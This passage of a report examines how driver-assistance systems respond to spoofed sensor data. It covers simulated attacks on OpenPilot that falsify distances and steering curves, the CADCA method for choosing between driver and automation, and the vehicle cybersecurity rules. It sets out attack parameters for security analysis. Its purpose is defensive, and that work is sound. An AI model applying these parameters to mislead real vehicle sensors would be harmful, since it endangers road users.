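| Show it as uncertain | 10, plus 1,978 false uncertain signals | Fewer than 1 if the driver acts on uncertain signals, 10 if not | 5 if the driver acts on them, 100 if not |
| Warn anyway | 1,988 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |
| Hand over | 10, plus 1,988 handovers | Depends on the driver | Depends on the driver |

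Dropping the alert eliminates more than 99 percent of the false alarms, but an attacker can then suppress real warnings by blinding one sensor. Warning anyway prevents this but causes many more false alarms.

An uncertain signal is a compromise, and how well it works depends on how the driver responds. With ten-second intervals, a driver would see about seven false uncertain signals an hour, and many drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

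Handing control to the driver takes time. Chen and Shin, whose method is described below, allow 4.5 seconds for a smooth transfer and 2.6 seconds for a driver to react in an emergency. A handover is therefore a better response to a sensor that stays unreliable than to a sudden obstacle.

A manufacturer could combine these responses, for example by showing a quiet symbol for a distant object and sounding a full warning if the time to collision becomes short.

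European speed assistance systems must already show some kinds of uncertainty. If the system cannot determine the speed limit, it must tell the driver and show a prominent question mark beside any limit it assumes. It must also show a constant failure signal if something covers a sensor, but not for temporary problems such as sun glare. A short burst of light from an attacker might fall under the same exception, so the driver might not learn that the camera was blinded.

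The rules also allow some time to check a doubtful sign. In systems that use a sound, a flashing visual warning must start within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. At a steady speed, the sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds, depending on how far the car is over the limit.

### Emergency braking, command limits and a simulated driver

In their 2025 simulations, Chen and colleagues tested how well three safety interventions protected a car running OpenPilot from false camera data. The interventions were automatic emergency braking, limits on the software's acceleration and braking commands, and a simulated driver.

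The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, including a sudden stop and another vehicle cutting in. One attack overstated the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 metres when that vehicle was within 80 metres, by 15 metres when it was within 25, and by 38 metres when it was within 20. Another made a 3 percent change to the curve that the software planned to follow, to imitate a patch on the road. A third combined the two.

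The researchers planned 120 runs of each attack with each combination of interventions. The table shows the share that ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Interventions | False distance | False steering curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency braking with the false data | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Emergency braking with independent data | 0% | 59% | 58% |
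| Driver | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Driver and command limits | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with the false data | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with independent data | 0% | 47% | 48% |
| Machine-learning controller with correct data | 68% | 60% | 77% |

*The rates are 100 percent minus the reported share of accidents prevented. For the driver alone under the false-distance attack, the separately reported accident types add up to only 52 percent, so one of the published figures must be wrong.*

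OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly on a bend. The attacks therefore did not cause every accident in the table.

The machine-learning controller almost eliminated forward collisions in the false-distance attack, but it often made the car leave its lane.

#### Why the backup needs its own data

Emergency braking prevented every accident in the false-distance attack when it had independent data, but only 19 percent when it used the false data. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a car travelling at 16 metres per second is 9 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second. The true time to collision is 3 seconds. In this study, emergency braking starts when the time to collision falls below the car's speed divided by 3.8, here 4.2 seconds, so the car should already be braking. With the 38-metre error, the system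 instead calculates

(9 m + 38 m) ÷ 3 m/s ≈ 15.7 s

and does not brake. Even at the moment of impact, it would calculate 12.7 seconds.

A separate braking computer doesn't help if it uses the same false distance. A second camera could capture the same false image. A radar would not, but an attacker who controlled the in-car network might alter its readings before they reached the brakes. Chen and colleagues note that emergency braking has its own sensors in some cars, while in others it may use the same data as the assistance system or be off when that system is active.

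The perfect result is also a best case, because the independent data in the simulation were always correct. In the earlier cruise control simulations by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, emergency braking had its own unaltered camera, but almost half the attacks still caused a collision. That car was travelling at 60 mph, and the team used a different simulator. A backup against this kind of attack therefore needs independent data, but having them doesn't guarantee that the backup will brake in time.

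Independent data made little difference when the attack altered only the steering. Emergency braking prevented some of these accidents because the car was also approaching the vehicle ahead and stopped before leaving its lane.

#### When interventions conflict

When the attack altered both distance and steering, the accident rate was 31 percent with only the simulated driver intervening and 48 to 62 percent when other interventions were active too. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver and could override a response that would have kept the car in its lane.

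Their figures suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The highest of these rates, 62 percent, occurred with the driver and the command limits but no emergency braking, and adding emergency braking reduced it. The command limits may therefore have interfered with the driver more than the braking did. The study did not test the driver with emergency braking but no command limits, a combination that would have helped to separate the two effects.

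#### The simulated driver

The driver model followed fixed rules much like those in the earlier cruise control simulations, with the same 2.5-second reaction time. It also braked when a vehicle cut in, and steered back towards the centre of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the car came within half a metre of a lane line.

Chen and colleagues also varied the simulated driver's reaction time, with no other intervention active. Reducing it from 3.5 seconds to 1 second cut the accident rate from 60 to 23 percent in the steering attack, but only from 58 to 47 percent in the distance attack. The difference may be because the driver treated a gap as dangerous only when it was very short.

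The model also did not include drivers looking away or doubting a warning, so the results cannot show how false alarms or overconfidence would change the accident rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not represent human behaviour in an emergency, and that they did not test a real vehicle.

### Choosing between the driver and the car

*Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) addresses the problem of fixed priorities between the human and the automatic system. In its example, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system meant to prevent stalls had priority over the pilots and pushed the nose down because a sensor was faulty. Always giving the human priority is also dangerous, because a driver or pilot can make a fatal mistake.

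Their method, called CADCA, decides whether to follow the driver or the automated system in three steps.

**1. Find contradictions.** The software compares small, overlapping groups of data, such as a vehicle's position with its speed, its speed with its acceleration, and the measured distance between two vehicles with their reported positions. For example, another vehicle's reported speed might jump from 10 to 20 metres per second while its reported acceleration stays at zero and its reported position still changes by only 1 metre every tenth of a second. The speed contradicts both the acceleration and the position. If the position also agrees with the radar, the speed is probably false.

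**2. Reconstruct what may be happening.** Several explanations can fit the same contradictions. One algorithm searches for the explanation with the fewest false values, and another for the one with the fewest compromised vehicles. Others treat the car's own data as correct, or as the only data that are wrong. For each explanation, the software replaces the suspect values with estimates from the remaining data or with the last values it accepted as correct.

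**3. Choose a command.** The software predicts whether each command could lead to a collision under each explanation:

- If neither command appears dangerous, the car follows the driver.
- If only one appears dangerous, the car follows the other.
- If both appear dangerous, the car follows the one with the longer time to collision under the most likely explanation.

The third rule may only delay a crash, but it gives the driver and the car more time to respond.

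#### What the 15,700 tests covered

Chen and Shin ran more than 15,700 test cases in simulation. The car had a front camera and a radar, and received radio messages from up to five nearby vehicles. At least one of the two commands in each case would have caused a collision. The table shows how often CADCA blocked a dangerous command and prevented the collision.

| Attack | Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | Unsafe lane change | Collision from the side | Intersection |
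|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false value: another vehicle's speed, wrong by 5 to 15 m/s | Over 98% | At least 93% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| A consistent set of false radio data, with the position wrong by 10 to 25 m | Over 92% | 42% to 64% | Over 92% | 42% to 64% |
| False radio data plus unreliable sensors, with distances wrong by 6 to 10 m | 90% to 98% | 50% to 94% | 95% to 100% | 100% |

*In the second row, 42% to 64% is the combined range for lane changes and intersections.*

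The paper's summary gives a 98 percent success rate in rear-end situations, which is near the top of the range. The rate fell to about 90 percent in some rear-end tests with unreliable sensors. CADCA did worse in many lane-change tests because it could not predict the other vehicle's manoeuvre from false data.

Some results are also less precise than you would expect from the total number of tests. The lane-change percentages in the last row are all multiples of one eighteenth, so each may come from as few as 18 dangerous commands.

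CADCA rarely blocked safe commands. It blocked none when only one value was false, but it blocked about 11 percent in the side-collision tests with very poor sensors.

The attacks changed data about real vehicles or made the sensors less likely to detect them. None involved a projected pedestrian or a phantom vehicle, so the 98 percent figure does not apply to those. Chen and Shin also accept that CADCA cannot detect an attack that falsifies all the relevant data consistently. CADCA would have fewer values to compare without radio messages from other vehicles.

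The method needed about 33 milliseconds to process 50 vehicles on a 2016 laptop, so it should be fast enough to use in a car. But it chooses between driving commands, and a Level 0 car that only warns has no second command to choose. Such a car could still use the first two steps to check whether a warning is plausible.

### What the rules require

| Rule | False signals from outside the car | Tests | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
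|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Covered in general terms | Required, but not specified attack by attack | More vehicle types since January 2025, with further amendments under discussion |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A risk to manage, with no prescribed defence | No prescribed technical solution to test | Second edition planned |
| ISO 21448 | Excluded if they are a cybersecurity threat | Guidance on verification and validation | Revision under way |
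| EU speed assistance rules | Performance tests use genuine signs | Specified tests and a drive on public roads | Two-year reporting period ended in July 2026 |

#### UN Regulation No. 155

UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle regulations, sets cybersecurity rules for manufacturers in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Manufacturers must manage cyber risks from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. Each manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type before an authority approves that type.

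The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed radio and satellite-positioning messages, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The list doesn't mention false radar echoes or projected signs, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk.

The defences listed in the regulation suit messages better than sensors. A car must verify that a message is authentic and unaltered, but a radar echo or a roadside sign has no digital signature to check. For interference with sensors, the regulation lists security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop someone from aiming a transmitter at a radar. If a listed defence is not sufficient, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one. The regulation also mentions comparing data from different sources, but only as something that "could" reduce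 the risk.

Manufacturers must test their security measures before approval. The approval authority must also test a sample of these measures on a vehicle, focusing on risks the manufacturer has assessed as high. If the manufacturer has assessed sensor spoofing as a low risk, the authority might not test the defences against it.

The latest version of the regulation took effect on 10 January 2025 and added motorcycles and other light vehicles. An earlier amendment, in force since January 2024, improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. The 2026 proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs mainly cover modified vehicles, separately approved components and companies that operate automated vehicles. None of the summaries includes a new test for spoofed radars or cameras.

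The regulation has also spread to more markets. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, says the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

#### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448

ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risks throughout the life of a car's electronics, including its sensors. It prescribes no specific technology or solution, so manufacturers that follow it can still choose their own defence against spoofing.

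In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the working group, expected work on the new edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The scope will not change, but the new edition will absorb a separate document on verification and validation. In July 2026, ISO/SAE (2026) also had a draft companion document on cybersecurity assurance levels and attack feasibility.

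ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. It gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and expressly excludes cybersecurity threats.

ISO 21448 applies if a Tesla mistakes an ordinary Burger King sign for a stop sign, but an advertisement that an attacker designs to cause the same mistake is a cybersecurity matter, which the standard doesn't cover. Better sign recognition might prevent both errors, so a manufacturer that assigned them to separate teams could miss a shared solution. In July 2026, ISO listed a revision of the standard at the working-draft stage, with cybersecurity still outside its scope.

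#### The EU duty to fit speed assistance

Sekadakis and colleagues list speed assistance and automatic emergency braking as mandatory in new EU cars from 2024, with forward collision warning as standard alongside emergency braking. Blind-spot warning is only recommended. Drivers can switch speed assistance off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

The European Commission's rules include more specific performance tests than the UN regulation. During a drive on public roads, the system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the total distance and at least 80 percent of the distance on each of three types of road. The signs must be genuine, undamaged and correctly placed, so a system could get a perfect score and still accept a forged sign.

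It could also pass while showing the wrong limit for one kilometre in ten, so a driver who sees a strange limit has little reason to suspect an attack. The rules require either protection against "simple unauthorised modification" of the system or a second way to check that it works, but this requirement concerns tampering with the car itself.

For two years from July 2024, approval authorities had to send the Commission data on how often drivers switched speed assistance off or overrode its limits. The data could show that drivers overrode a limit, but not whether the limit was wrong.

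#### Monitoring after sale

Sekadakis and colleagues argue that the UN rules are not enough without continuous monitoring of cars on the road, and that the EU lacks a common system for this. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles for attacks, report to the authorities at least once a year and make it possible to investigate attacks afterwards. But it does not specify that cars must store the raw radar or camera data that could reveal a brief phantom.
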